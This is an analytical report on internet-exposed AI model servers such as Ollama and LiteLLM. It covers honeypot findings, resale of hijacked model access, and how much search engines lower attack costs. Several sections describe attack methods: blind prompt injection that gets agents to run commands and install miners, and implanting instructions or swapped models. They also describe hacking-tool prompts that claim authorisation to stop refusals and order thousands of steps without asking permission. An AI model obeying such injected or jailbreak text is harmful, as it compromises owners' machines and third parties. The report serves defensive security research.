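The filter can wrongly remove a busy shared machine that really does run 46 services, and wrongly keep a decoy that imitates only one program. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoys that each pose as a misconfigured Ollama, vLLM or LiteLLM server. A count of services might not catch them. Fourteen decoys would not distort a census, but nobody knows how many similar ones other people are running.

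### Exposed, open and ready to answer

Exposed servers can still require authentication, so even a perfect count of them could greatly overstate how many are open. Marr found more than 12,000 exposed copies of Open WebUI, a chat interface that people often put in front of Ollama, but only 24 lacked authentication. In Hou and colleagues' sample, only 2 of 381 Open WebUI services responded to requests sent without credentials.

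Checks for a login can also mislead. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, only 2% of which had an HTTP authentication gate. Some of the other 98% may still have required a password. HTTP authentication stops a visitor before any page loads, whereas programs such as Open WebUI load a page and then require a password, so a check for HTTP authentication will miss their login.

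Ollama has no login of its own, so exposed copies are much more likely to be open. LeakIX and Rapid7 both counted only open servers, and their figures for Germany are close: LeakIX found 1,364 in February and Rapid7 found 1,306 in November 2026. insecurestack's Shodan search in April returned 3,550 there, and presumably included decoys, old entries and servers behind a proxy that requires a password. LeakIX and Rapid7 differ more on the United States, where they found 1,829 and 1,097 servers. The two companies scanned in different ways, so the lower total in November is weak evidence that owners have been closing their servers.

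Not every open server answers a prompt. The share that did was 14% for Censys, 19% for Cisco and 31% for Marr, who takes the rise since Cisco's study as a sign that the problem is growing. But Marr describes sending "Hello" only to servers that listed a model, while Cisco's percentage includes servers with no model, and that difference alone would make Marr's share higher.

A server may fail to answer a prompt for several innocent reasons. A large model may take so long to load that the scanner times out, and Censys could not tell how many of its failures happened this way. A listed model may also run in Ollama's own cloud instead of on the server. Cornelißen writes that 79% of the open servers in Rapid7's scan listed at least one such model, which a stranger could use only if the owner had signed the server in to an Ollama account. Rapid7 sent no prompts, so it does not know how many owners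 had signed in.

Hou and colleagues report a much higher share. Of the 384 entries they sampled, 220 (57%) responded to text-generation requests, which would mean about 89,000 responsive entries in FOFA's index. However, 289 entries responded to requests for the model list and only 9 to requests for the software version, which casts doubt on the result because Ollama normally provides both without a login. Hou and colleagues attribute this to owners hardening their servers, but it would be odd to hide the version and leave the model open. Decoys that imitate only the most popular requests would produce the same pattern, as would a fault in the probing.

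insecurestack's figure of 8–12% measures something else. It is the share of 254 sampled servers in the EU that had a model in memory at the time of the check. Ollama loads a model when a request arrives, so many of the remaining servers could have answered too. Even an empty server may be usable by a stranger who first has it download a model.

### Advertised and connected tools

The tool-calling label on over 48% of the hosts in SentinelLABS's data describes only the model, though SentinelLABS treats it as a sign that the hosts can run code and reach external systems. For example, a program might send a model a question about tomorrow's weather and a description of a weather tool. A model with the label can return a request for that tool in a form the program can read. The program then runs the tool and sends back the result, which the model uses to write an answer.

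On a plain Ollama server, the stranger who sends the prompt has to supply and run the tools. The tool-calling label means that the model could direct an agent at the owner's expense, not that it can open the owner's files. It also shows little about the owner's intentions, because the ability belongs to the model. Someone who downloads a popular model to summarise emails may advertise tool-calling without having connected a tool. The 48% is a share of hosts seen over 293 days, so it does not mean that 84,000 such servers were online at once.

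The label can also miss real tools. An agent program may hold the tools and use Ollama only to produce text, in which case they won't appear in Ollama's replies. Some other services display what they are connected to. Marr found 92 open copies among more than 2,650 exposed copies of Flowise, a platform for building AI agents. One showed tools for writing files and running code. These 92 come from a partial sample, but they are a better guide to connected tools than the label on 84,000 Ollama hosts.

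Cornelißen reports that 28% of the servers in Rapid7's scan had an embedding model, which converts text into numbers so that a program can search it by meaning. Rapid7 suspects that many of these servers are connected to company documents. The presence of an embedding model is consistent with that but doesn't prove it.

### How many a stranger could use on a given day

For Ollama, the evidence supports a range of roughly 1,500 to 12,000 exposed servers. The lower figure is the number that answered Censys's prompts in September 2025. Some of these could have been decoys, but Censys sorted the replies to one question into 812 groups of similar text, so they can't all have come from one decoy program with a stock answer. The upper figure is LeakIX's count of servers without authentication, and Rapid7's 7,675 is the most recent estimate between the two. The number of servers a stranger could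 use immediately is near the bottom of the range, but considerably more are usable if the stranger installs a model first.

Other model servers would probably add little to the count. If Hou and colleagues' samples are representative, about 700 of FOFA's entries for vLLM, llama.cpp, GPT4All and Llamafile combined would respond without credentials, and some of those are probably duplicates.

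## How do attackers look for exposed AI services, and what do they want from them?

Most of what researchers know about attackers' interest in open model servers comes from honeypots, which are decoy servers. A honeypot has no legitimate users, so anyone who contacts it is scanning or has found it through someone else's scan. Most visitors seem to be looking for a server that will run a capable model for free. Smaller numbers try to steal credentials, mine cryptocurrency or reach other systems through the server, and a few have tried to use the model to run automated hacking tools.

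### Checking which models answer

GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, counted 91,403 "attack sessions" on its decoy Ollama servers between October 2025 and January 2026. Two IP addresses produced 80,469 of these (88%) in eleven days from 28 December, with requests to at least 73 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers. GreyNoise believes the attackers were looking for misconfigured proxies that give strangers access to paid models. The choice of models supports this, because an ordinary Ollama server can't run GPT-4o or Claude itself.

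The most common of these innocent-looking prompts was "hi", which GreyNoise recorded 32,716 times, followed by a question about the number of states in the United States. About 2,000 prompts were about how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry". Any sensible answer shows that a model is running, and its wording or mistakes may help to identify the model. Stevens (2026), in *How many states are there in the United States?*, reports the same question in honeypot logs for the SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks attacks. He judged that the senders wanted to find open models to use, not necessarily to exploit.

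*Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) reports another 35,000 sessions on Pillar Security's decoys that same winter, about 972 a day. Unlike GreyNoise's study, it links the scanning to a business that resells access to models.

Zenity Labs ran decoys that imitated Ollama, LiteLLM, LangServe and OpenClaw from February to June 2026. It recorded about 60,000 "liveness" requests, which check whether a server is working, from 235 addresses, and about 31,000 requests for model lists from roughly 1,000 addresses. One address sent "Hi" to eight models 2,619 times each, and another sent "hello" about 23,000 times to 31 models while trying 40 keys. If Zenity counted these greetings as liveness requests, as their wording suggests, the two addresses sent nearly three quarters of all the liveness requests.

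Some visitors also check whether they have found a decoy. Lenhard ran his 14 decoys for four weeks from late October 2026, and the prompt they received most often was a riddle about a farmer whose sheep run away. The numbers in the riddle changed every time, so a stored answer would be wrong. Elzer and colleagues ran four decoys at the Technical University of Denmark and a cloud company, and recorded over 1,500 requests to reverse a random string of letters.

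| Study | Period | What the decoys imitated | Activity recorded | Source addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GreyNoise | October 2025 – January 2026 | Ollama | 91,403 sessions | 2 in the model-testing campaign; 62 in a campaign that misused model downloads |
| Cohen and Fogel | December 2025 – January 2026 | Model servers and MCP servers | 35,000 sessions | Not stated |
| Zenity Labs | 22 February – 3 June 2026 | Ollama, LiteLLM, LangServe, OpenClaw | About 60,000 liveness requests and 31,000 model-list requests | Over 1,400 |
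| Elzer and colleagues | 29 June – 20 September 2026 | Ollama (4 decoys) | 290,887 requests | 2,793 |
| Lenhard | Four weeks from late October 2026 | Ollama, vLLM, LiteLLM (14 decoys) | 426,832 requests | 11,312 |

The larger totals at the bottom of the table don't show that interest has grown. The Danish study's decoys received an average of about 870 requests a day each, compared with about 1,090 for Lenhard's. One address sent 63,690 requests to a single Danish decoy, 22% of the study's total, so one very active address could account for most of a difference this large.

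The studies differ on how many visitors go on to use a model. Lenhard found that only about 6% of addresses sent a model a generation request, while in the Danish study at least 36% sent a request to one of Ollama's text-generation functions. Lenhard's decoys also attracted people looking for configuration files or flaws in unrelated software, which lowers his percentage, but there were too few of these visitors to explain the gap.

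### What the counts measure

A session is a series of requests from one visitor. Elzer and colleagues, for example, end a session after 30 minutes without a new request. A session doesn't have to involve a break-in, and GreyNoise's "attack sessions" include visits from people who only sent "hi". Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* uses a stricter category, attack attempts, and reports nearly 10,000 of them, compared with roughly 90,000 requests that checked whether a server was running or asked which models it had.

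GreyNoise also reports some figures in prompts and others in sessions. The five most common prompts appeared 88,570 times in total, more than the number of sessions in the model-testing campaign. Either some sessions contained several prompts or the list includes traffic from outside the campaign.

The number of addresses doesn't show how many attackers there are. In the Danish study, 65% of addresses contacted only one of the four decoys. Some of these addresses probably belonged to separate visitors, while others may have belonged to one operator who spread requests across many rented machines.

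Researchers also have to infer what visitors want, and they can disagree about the same behaviour. In GreyNoise's other campaign, visitors tried server-side request forgery, tricking a server into sending requests on someone else's behalf. Ollama can download a model from an address the caller supplies. If a visitor supplies an address they control and the server contacts it, the visitor learns that they can direct the server's requests, perhaps to machines inside the owner's network.

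These attempts came from 62 addresses in 27 countries, but 99% of them had the same technical signature, so the senders were probably using the same tool. GreyNoise thinks the senders were probably researchers or people hunting for bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay for reports of flaws. But it said the scale of the campaign, and a burst of 1,688 sessions in 48 hours over Christmas, suggested that some of them were pushing ethical boundaries. Zenity Labs saw the same technique over three weeks in spring 2026 and took a harsher view of the people using it, titling its report *Threat Actors Are Using Ollama's Model Downloader as a Server-Side Weapon*.

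Honeypots can understate what attackers do as well as overstate it. Visitors who recognise a decoy leave, and those who stay can't do much with one that has no model behind it. Elzer and colleagues saw nobody use their decoys to attack third parties, but the decoys were so simple that an automated hacking tool would soon have failed on them.

Most of the figures come from companies that sell protection and so have an incentive to describe ordinary scanning as an attack. Zenity builds detection rules from what its decoys record, GreyNoise gave its customers a separate briefing on the two campaigns, and Lenhard's company uses its decoys to improve a fraud-detection product. That incentive doesn't explain their main finding, however, because the Danish university study found much the same thing. In that study, 79% of requests were only for information about the server or its models, and the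 researchers have published their data and code.

### Reselling access

In May 2024, the security company Sysdig coined the term LLMjacking for using stolen cloud credentials to run AI models at a victim's expense. Sysdig estimated at the time that a victim could lose up to $46,000 a day, according to *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026). By 2025, sellers on a black market were routing customers' requests through stolen accounts. The term now also covers the use of open servers, which may have no credentials to steal.

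Cohen and Fogel describe a three-part supply chain. A network of bots scans for exposed model servers and MCP servers. A "validator" then tests what the bots find by trying placeholder keys, checking which models are available and assessing the quality of their answers. A marketplace sells access to models from more than 30 providers at discounts of 40–60%. It advertises on Discord and Telegram and accepts PayPal as well as cryptocurrency.

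Resellers can still make a large profit at such discounts. A customer might pay $50 for requests that would cost $100 from the provider. If the reseller sends those requests through someone else's gateway, the gateway's owner gets the $100 bill and the reseller keeps nearly all of the $50.

Pillar links the validator to the marketplace through shared infrastructure, and the gap of a few hours between public scans and validation attempts suggests that the operation uses scan results. The evidence that the marketplace resells access to open servers is weaker. The overview describes tests of Pillar's decoys but no requests from paying customers passing through them, which would be the clearest evidence. It is also unclear how many of the 35,000 sessions belonged to this operation. Pillar attributes 60% of attack traffic by late January to a different group that was looking for MCP servers.

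Stolen keys supply at least part of the market for resold model access. *The LLMJacked cloud bill is affecting SA organisations* (Juma, 2026) describes "LLM mixers", underground services that pool stolen cloud credentials and provider keys and resell access to the models. One service, which Google believes runs on stolen keys, offers unlimited use for about $60 a month (David, 2026, *LLMjacking*). An open gateway can supply the same commercial models as a stolen key, but an open Ollama server is less useful to these resellers because it usually offers only models that anyone can download.

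A dishonest seller could get around this by passing off a cheap model as a better one. Elzer and colleagues recorded 172 instructions telling their decoys' models to pretend to be Kimi K2.7 Code or GLM-5.2, which are more capable. Fraud is one possible explanation, though the senders may just have been testing whether the models followed instructions.

### Did GreyNoise and Pillar record the same operator?

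Pillar advises defenders to block a range of 256 addresses that it associates with the marketplace. One of the two addresses in GreyNoise's model-testing campaign is in that range, and that address sent 30,514 of the campaign's 80,469 sessions. The dates also overlap, and both companies describe someone testing which models a server offers before making serious use of them.

The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the addresses belong to a hosting company that probably has many unrelated criminal customers. Pillar calls the marketplace's hosting "bulletproof", meaning that the host tolerates customers whom others would remove. GreyNoise had also seen both of its addresses try to exploit more than 200 known vulnerabilities, which suggests a broader attack business or a machine that several customers have used. The other address, which sent the remaining 49,955 sessions, belongs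 to a different network outside Pillar's range.

Neither company says that it saw the other's operator. They plausibly recorded the same one, but a shared address range can't prove it. The two studies therefore aren't independent evidence of two criminal operations, but because each company ran its own decoys, they do independently show that someone was testing AI servers on a large scale that winter.

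### Keys, computing power and connected systems

Some attackers want the provider keys stored in a gateway. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes attackers who could run code on LiteLLM decoys. They read the master key from the running program's memory, which a search of the machine's files would have missed. On decoys that still used a well-known default key, attackers asked the model to name itself. Wiz thinks this helped them decide whether to steal the key, use the model or move on.

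Zenity recorded almost 3,000 attempts, from more than 20 addresses, to make LiteLLM send its keys to a server the attacker controlled. Like some of the attacks that Wiz saw, these relied on a published flaw. Sekoia, another security company, ran a decoy of the agent platform Flowise. One attacker stole the decoy's credentials and tried to misuse its AI agent.

Other attackers want ordinary computing power. Wiz repeatedly found them installing programs that mine cryptocurrency, which can make money even on a machine without a useful model. One attacker hid the miner in a folder named like the settings folder of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, where an administrator might overlook it.

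Attackers can also try to reach connected systems by giving an agent instructions. Wiz calls one such method blind prompt injection, because the attacker doesn't need to see the agent's answer. The attacker sends text telling the agent to run a command that makes the machine look up a domain name the attacker controls. If the lookup arrives, the attacker knows the agent can run commands, and then has it download a harmful program. Successful sessions on Wiz's decoys ended with a cryptocurrency miner.

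Wiz reconstructed these prompts from the commands that ran on the decoys and from published examples of similar attacks; it did not capture the original wording. The commands show that the attackers gained control of the machines, but the role of the prompts is an inference.

The studies also suggest different levels of attacker interest in MCP servers. Pillar's figure is 60% of attack traffic, while Lenhard classified 1.4% of requests as probes for MCP servers and agent tools. Lenhard's decoys imitated model servers and gateways, so they probably attracted fewer people looking for MCP servers. His figures also contain an error, since he gives 2,161 as the number of such requests in one place and as the number of addresses in another.

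Some visitors try to change the models. Elzer and colleagues recorded 3,832 requests to download models, from only 45 addresses. At least 501 of the requests were for uncensored ("abliterated") models. The researchers counted only 19 plainly harmful prompts, including requests for drug recipes.

Other changes could harm the owner or the owner's users. In 27 requests to the Danish decoys, visitors tried to add instructions that would make a model ask for Bitcoin donations. In another 29, they tried to create a model with the same name as an official one. Lenhard saw attempts to replace the model a server was running. If a company's coding assistant relies on an open Ollama server, a stranger could replace the server's model with one that recommends malicious commands. If the assistant runs those commands automatically, the attacker can gain access to the developers' machines without attacking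 them directly.

### Running hacking tools on someone else's model

On 12 June 2026, an attacker started using a misconfigured Ollama server to do the reasoning for an automated hacking tool. The session lasted about eight and a half hours, and the same tool returned two days later. A model server generally doesn't remember earlier requests, so the tool had to send its full instructions with each one. Sysdig could monitor the server, so it was able to work out from these instructions how the tool was built.

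The tool gave the model a series of narrow jobs: identifying the software on a target, matching it to known vulnerabilities, writing code to test them, searching captured files for passwords and choosing the next step. A separate program checked whether each attack had worked. This check reduces the harm from the model's mistakes, because the tool does not rely on the model to judge whether an attack succeeded.

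The requests named models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as well as ones that Ollama can run. Clark concludes that the operator had taken a tool that could use paid services and pointed it at a free server instead. This could save considerable money, since the tool made hundreds of requests to a model for each attack.

Even this case doesn't show that the operator meant to break into anyone's systems. Every target was on a private network. Some were fictional applications that the operator had apparently set up for practice, and others were addresses associated with a training service for hackers. The tool's instructions described its work as authorised testing, which Clark thinks was a way to stop the model from refusing, but he still describes the purpose as unclear. The operator was using a stranger's server without permission, but may have been developing the tool for legitimate tests.

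Zenity Labs' *Bring your own agent* describes three similar cases from spring 2026. In the one with a real target, someone sent a decoy a 140,000-character prompt containing the instructions for Strix, an autonomous security testing tool, and directed it at a French auction site. The instructions were to keep going for at least 2,000 steps without asking permission. Repeated commands to retry suggest a person was steering it. Zenity blocked the attempt before it finished.

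Another operator connected a decoy to HexStrike AI, which lets a model control more than 150 security tools, but gave it no target. The third operator tried to use a LiteLLM decoy with OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The instructions claimed legal authority to reverse-engineer websites and told the model not to give ethical warnings, but the visible user messages were only greetings and other tests.

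Zenity's summary, *Proof Over Prediction*, makes these cases sound more successful than they were. It says attackers are running offensive agents against live third parties, but the research post describes one attempt against a live site, which Zenity stopped. The summary also mentions a more mundane use of open servers. After using up its credits with a paid provider, one group ran a system of five AI agents through a decoy, and its error logs showed that the decoy was a backup for when other services failed.

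Attackers also appear to have begun automating the hijacking. The more recent *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports that attackers built an AI agent that takes over exposed models and uses them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency.

### Losses and traces on real systems

The clearest evidence of financial losses comes from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), which draws on work for victims by Mandiant, Google's incident-response team. Some victims faced fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, over twice Sysdig's worst-case estimate from 2024. Sugue's *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (2026) reports that the victims included financial, retail, technology and transport companies in the Americas and Asia Pacific. Muncaster's *LLMJacking is Costing Some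 Businesses Up to $1m* (2026) reports total losses of up to $1 million.

The attacks that Sugue describes involved stolen credentials and hijacked sessions, so these losses show what stolen access to commercial models can cost. They aren't estimates of the cost of leaving a model server open. An open gateway could lead to a similar bill, but an Ollama server that runs models on its owner's hardware could not.

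The best evidence about open Ollama servers that doesn't come from honeypots is Rapid7's scan of 10 November 2026. Cornelißen reports that Rapid7 found signs of outside access in the model lists of 4,209 of 7,675 open servers (55%). On 3,091 servers, some model names looked like markers left by a visitor, and some of these names included the server's own IP address. On 1,817, someone had downloaded models from a bare IP address instead of a named source. The two groups total 4,908, so at least 699 servers had both signs.

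The percentage could be too high if the scan included many decoys or if some owners created the models themselves. But an owner has little reason to put the server's public address in a model's name, so the markers are fairly good evidence that strangers have changed real servers. Elzer and colleagues recorded 2,232 download requests with similar names, which they think were tests of what a visitor could do.

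The traces show little about how much harm owners suffered. Ransomfeed's *I server Ollama esposti mostrano segni di attività non autorizzate* raises the possibility that strangers used owners' cloud credits, but this is possible only if an owner had connected the server to a paid account. A marker does almost no harm, and a researcher could have left it to show that the server was open. But anyone who could add a marker could also have deleted or replaced the owner's models.

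## Do public scanners and search engines make attacks cheaper?

Public tools make it much easier to find an exposed model server, but finding one already took little time or money. An attacker with a rented machine and free software can check almost every public address for Ollama's default port in under an hour. Public tools help more when the attacker can't run such a scan or when the service is harder to find or attack. There is little direct evidence of how many attacks happen because these tools make the work easier.

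### Four parts of the cost

An attack on an exposed server has four parts. Each can require time, money or skill, or carry some risk of being noticed. Discovery means finding addresses that respond. Identification means working out which software runs there. Validation means checking that the server is worth attacking, for example that it has a working model and doesn't require a password. Exploitation means sending prompts to the server, stealing keys or taking control of the machine.

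| Part | What the attacker has to do | What a device search engine saves | What an AI scanner saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Try a port on billions of addresses | Nearly all of the work | Little by itself; Cisco's tool and AIMap get addresses from Shodan |
| Identification | Send follow-up requests and interpret the replies | Most of the work for popular programs | Most of the work, including for some less common programs |
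| Validation | Check for a password, list models, send a prompt | Some, if the index stores model lists or test results | Most of the work in Cisco's tool and AIMap |
| Exploitation | Use the server or break into it | Nothing | Some of the work in AIMap, which includes attack tests |

Some search engines already do part of the validation. When Censys sent prompts to 10,600 Ollama servers, it already knew from its scans which models they had. An attacker with the same records could skip servers that have no model. LeakIX also tests for weaknesses. According to its *What We Found Scanning the Internet in 2026* (2026), it continuously runs 211 detection plugins across the IPv4 internet, some of them for AI tools.

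Checking that an open Ollama server works is almost the same as exploiting it, because a prompt that tests the model also uses it. Other targets require more skill. Wiz notes that whoever wrote the code that took LiteLLM's master key from memory had to know the program's internals. The person who ran it may not have known them, because people can use a tool without the expertise needed to write it.

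The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) shows in unusual detail how one attacker divided up the work. The attacker had left more than 13,000 files on an exposed server. According to those files, the operation scanned millions of targets for a flaw in web applications and logged more than 900 successful break-ins. The attacker downloaded the target lists from a third party's website and used their own software for the later steps, including scoring hits, collecting credentials and sending a one-line summary of each victim to the messaging app Telegram. Keys for AI providers were the largest category of stolen credentials. The targets were web applications, not model servers, but the files suggest that finding targets was one of the easier parts of the job.

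### How much time an index saves

An attacker who wants to use other people's Ollama servers for free has about 3.7 billion public IPv4 addresses to search, excluding reserved ranges. In April 2026, insecurestack found about 25,000 Ollama servers in Shodan. About 3,500 of them would be usable if 14% respond to prompts, as in Censys's study, or about 8,000 if 31% do, as Marr found.

An attacker who tries addresses at random needs an average of about 460,000 probes to reach one usable server if there are 8,000, or 1,060,000 if there are 3,500. With Shodan's list, the attacker needs to try three to seven entries.

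These inputs aren't fully compatible, because they come from different samples and Shodan's list probably includes decoys. The counts in the previous sections support a wider range of 1,500 to 12,000 usable servers, which would give about 310,000 to 2.5 million blind probes, compared with 2 to 17 list entries.

Using the list instead of searching blindly reduces the number of attempts by the same factor, however many servers are usable. If there are N addresses, L listed servers and U usable ones, blind search takes N/U probes to find a usable server and the list takes L/U. The reduction is therefore a factor of N/L, or about 148,000, assuming the list includes all the usable servers.

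That factor greatly overstates the time saved, because a blind probe is a tiny packet and takes almost no time to send. *Ten Years of ZMap* (Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues, 2024) reports that the free scanner ZMap can send up to 1.488 million probes a second over a one-gigabit connection. At that speed, 3.7 billion probes take about 41 minutes. If about 80% of the usable servers are on Ollama's default port, as Shodan's data suggest, one sweep reaches 2,800 to 6,400 of them, which works out to less than a second of scanning per usable server.

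Identification could take longer than the sweep. Durumeric and colleagues explain that an apparently open port may have no service behind it, because other devices on the network often answer connection attempts. If 1% of addresses appeared to have the port open, an attacker would have 37 million to check, which would take a little over ten hours at 1,000 a second. Shodan has already done this work, so on these assumptions its index saves about half a day. Attackers then have to send much the same prompts to the Ollama servers whether they got the list from Shodan or made it themselves.

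### For whom the saving matters

Half a day matters little to a group that plans to resell access for months. An index would save much more time for someone who has to scan slowly, either because of a slow connection or because their hosting company closes accounts after complaints about scanning. At 1,000 probes a second, the limit SpooNMAP sets inside a client's network, the 41-minute sweep would take 43 days.

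An index also saves more work when the target is hard to find. Some Ollama servers use ports 80 and 443, as do millions of ordinary websites, so anyone looking for them on those ports has to sort through far more replies. MCP servers have no single port to scan.

A search engine also makes it easier for attackers to go unnoticed. A scan of the whole internet reaches companies such as GreyNoise, which record and publish the addresses that scan them. An attacker who searches Shodan instead doesn't contact any targets until validating them, and then contacts only about 25,000 machines.

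A stored index might also help attackers move quickly after someone announces a new flaw. Zenity first saw attempts to exploit CVE-2026-40217, a flaw in LiteLLM, within five days of its disclosure on 10 April 2026. Over six weeks, the attempts progressed from simple probes to efforts to run commands on the server. If an attack takes several days to develop, saving half a day on finding targets makes only a modest difference. It would matter more to someone who already had a working attack and wanted to use it before owners updated.

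### An experiment with listed and unlisted decoys

If search engines help attackers, listed servers should receive more attacks than similar unlisted ones. Izhikevich, Tran and colleagues (2023), in *Cloud Watching*, tested this with decoys on 33 addresses in Stanford University's network. The decoys imitated a website and two services for logging in to a machine remotely, SSH and Telnet. The researchers divided the addresses into three groups:

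- Eight control addresses had hosted no services for at least four years. The researchers blocked Censys and Shodan from reaching the decoys on them.
- Seven previously listed addresses had hosted a web page that both search engines had indexed. The researchers blocked Censys and Shodan from these as well.
- Eighteen newly listed addresses had also hosted no services for at least four years, but the researchers let one search engine find one service on each. Each combination of search engine and service had three addresses.

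The researchers left out Censys's and Shodan's own traffic. They counted traffic as malicious if the sender tried to log in, bypass a login or change something on the server. The table shows each group's hourly malicious traffic as a multiple of the control group's.

| Service | Listed on Censys | Listed on Shodan | Previously listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website (HTTP) | 4.0* | 5.8 | 7.3 |
| SSH | 2.5 | 2.8* | 1.7* |
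| Telnet | 1.6* | 1.3* | 1.8 |

An asterisk means the distribution of hourly traffic differed significantly from the control group's, often because of short bursts. A separate test checked whether the hourly volume was higher. Izhikevich and colleagues report significant increases on that test, including 7.3 for websites, 2.8 for SSH on Shodan and 1.6 for Telnet on Censys.

Izhikevich and colleagues describe the 7.3-fold increase inconsistently. Their discussion of the results attributes it to websites that Censys or Shodan lists. Their table gives it for previously listed addresses, and their introduction gives a similar figure for the same group. The table is probably right, so the better estimates for a current listing are 4.0 and 5.8. The 7.3 figure is also harder to interpret because the researchers had used those seven addresses to scan the internet. Some attackers may have noticed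 the addresses from those scans rather than through a search engine.

Three addresses per combination is a small sample, especially since attackers can treat identical decoys very differently. Elsewhere in the study, one of four identical decoys in Singapore attracted about a thousand times as many scanning addresses from one network as the others did.

Other search engines may have listed some of the control addresses, because the researchers blocked only Censys and Shodan. *Revealing the Black Box of Device Search Engine* (2024) found 665 addresses that scan for FOFA and 166 that scan for ZoomEye, another search engine. If either one listed the control addresses, the experiment would understate the effect of being listed. Most search engines are reluctant to publish the addresses they scan from, so it would be difficult to block them all in a replication.

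A more basic limitation is that the experiment measured where attacks went, not whether search engines increased the total. Suppose an attacker has time to attack 1,000 servers a day. If the attacker chooses them all from Shodan's listings instead of finding them by scanning, listed servers will receive more attacks, but the total will stay the same.

Some scanners appeared to use Censys to decide what to avoid. Three networks scanned the websites that Censys had not listed but avoided all the ones it had listed. They still scanned addresses that Censys had listed only in the past, so they were probably using current Censys data.

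The experiment did not include AI servers. I expect the effect on them to be in the same direction, but not the same size. The increase was smallest for Telnet, which botnets try almost everywhere, and largest for websites. Model servers also use HTTP and are rare, so a list of them should be useful to attackers. But Ollama has a default port, so scanning for its servers without a list is easier than searching for one kind of website among millions.

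### Later and smaller experiments

No published study seems to have repeated this experiment with AI decoys. The other evidence is weaker and points in different directions.

SANS Internet Storm Center reports that a student at its training institute found no significant difference in attack traffic whether or not Shodan listed an address. The student also found that many of the addresses Shodan appears to scan from aren't openly identified as Shodan's. This makes it hard to be sure that an address is really unlisted, so the result is only modest evidence that listing doesn't affect attack traffic.

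The security firm Comparitech left a fake database exposed for 11 days. According to TechRadar's *Here’s what happens when you lay a trap for cybercriminals*, the first attack came after 8.5 hours, before any search engine had listed the database. Shodan listed it after five days, and two attacks followed within a minute. That day also had the most attacks, 22, but this was only about 40% above the daily average of 16 (175 attacks over 11 days). With a single decoy, a peak of that size could easily be chance.

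*Inside the Scanners Hunting Exposed AI Infrastructure* (CyberDesserts, 2026) describes a decoy that ran for 72 hours with 13 exposed services. Scanners reached it within hours, but Shodan took about two days to list it and then listed only one of its services. Censys listed six during the same period. The early scanners could not have found the decoy through Shodan, although some could have found it through Censys.

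One group of seven addresses sent 75.7% of the traffic. They requested the same 491 paths on every open port they found, whatever service was running there, so moving Ollama to an unusual port would not have hidden it. CyberDesserts thinks the group was a commercial or research scanner. It recorded no targeted attacks on the decoy's AI functions, and the clearly malicious visitors were looking for ordinary credentials and configuration files.

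Visitors from another seven addresses claimed a connection with Shodan but came from a different company's network. CyberDesserts suggests that someone was taking targets from Shodan and scanning them again. That is plausible, but the only evidence of a connection is the name the visitors gave, which anyone can fake.

### Do resellers follow public scans within hours?

Cohen and Fogel found that the reselling operation they studied tried to validate servers an average of 2 to 8 hours after public scanning activity. They take this as a sign that the operation either monitors public scan results or does its own scanning. Elsewhere in the article, they drop the second possibility and say the attackers use Shodan and Censys.

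We can't tell from the timing alone which explanation is right, because public scanners visit so often that almost any visit will follow one of theirs within hours. CyberDesserts recorded roughly two dozen Censys addresses in 72 hours. If each visited once at a random time, Censys visited about every three hours, and someone who had never used it would arrive, on average, about three hours after its latest visit. That delay is within Cohen and Fogel's range, so they would need to show that the delay was shorter or more regular than expected by chance.

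A search engine can also scan a server well before listing it. If Shodan lists a server two days after scanning it, a validation attempt four hours after the scan can't be a response to the listing. Censys may list servers quickly enough for its listings to explain such attempts, and some search results do appear within hours.

GreyNoise's data provide some evidence that the operator did its own scanning. The two addresses in the model-testing campaign GreyNoise observed, one of them in the reseller's range, had contacted its sensors more than four million times, which suggests broad scanning. But the link to the reseller is uncertain, and even an operator that scans widely could take some targets from an index.

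A decoy server could test the claim more directly by showing Censys's scanners a made-up model name and everyone else a different one. A visitor who later asked for the name shown to Censys would almost certainly have got it from Censys's records. Researchers could use a different name for each search engine to see which engines attackers rely on.

### Traces of public tools in attacks

Attackers use public scanning tools. Durumeric and colleagues report that variants of the Mirai and Medusa botnets included ZMap in their malware between 2021 and 2023. ZMap also accounted for about 35% of internet-wide TCP scan packets in early 2024, but most of its traffic came from security companies and cloud providers, so this figure doesn't measure how much malicious scanning depends on ZMap. It may also undercount ZMap's use, because modified copies can leave out the number that identifies its packets.

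Two studies of AI decoys found traces of public testing tools. GreyNoise thinks the visitors who misused Ollama's model downloads probably used Nuclei, the template-based program that AIMap also uses. To check whether their attempts worked, they used a public callback service, which records when a tested server connects to it. These visitors may have been researchers, but the attackers Wiz recorded used similar services.

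The traces don't show what the attackers would have done without these tools. Someone who uses a free callback service might otherwise have set up a private one in an afternoon or given up, and the traffic would look the same in either case.

There is less evidence that attackers use the dedicated AI scanners. GreyNoise's study ended before Bishop Fox released AIMap, and neither CyberDesserts nor Wiz names AIMap or Julius among the tools it saw. The lack of reported use is only weak evidence that attackers don't use them, because Julius sends fairly ordinary web requests and researchers could mistake some of AIMap's traffic for that of another Nuclei user.

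At least one attacker had a custom scanner for finding public LiteLLM servers, and so evidently did not have to rely on a finished public tool. Zenity reports that the attacker accidentally sent a session of OpenAI's coding agent Codex through one of Zenity's decoys, and the session revealed the scanner and some of its results. Zenity does not say whether Codex wrote the scanner.

### The case that public tools add little

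The strongest reason to doubt that AI scanners make much difference is that the most common target, Ollama servers, is easy to find without them. Two simple requests are enough to identify an Ollama server and list its models. Anyone who can write a short script can combine these requests with ZMap, and a current coding model can write the script for someone who can't.

The attacker in The DFIR Report's investigation had this kind of help, using Anthropic's Claude Code to read the scanner's code, investigate missed targets, review test results and document the system. The documentation was good enough to rebuild parts of the program that fetched targets. As coding models improve, attackers' alternatives to a public scanner improve too, so a public scanner should make less difference.

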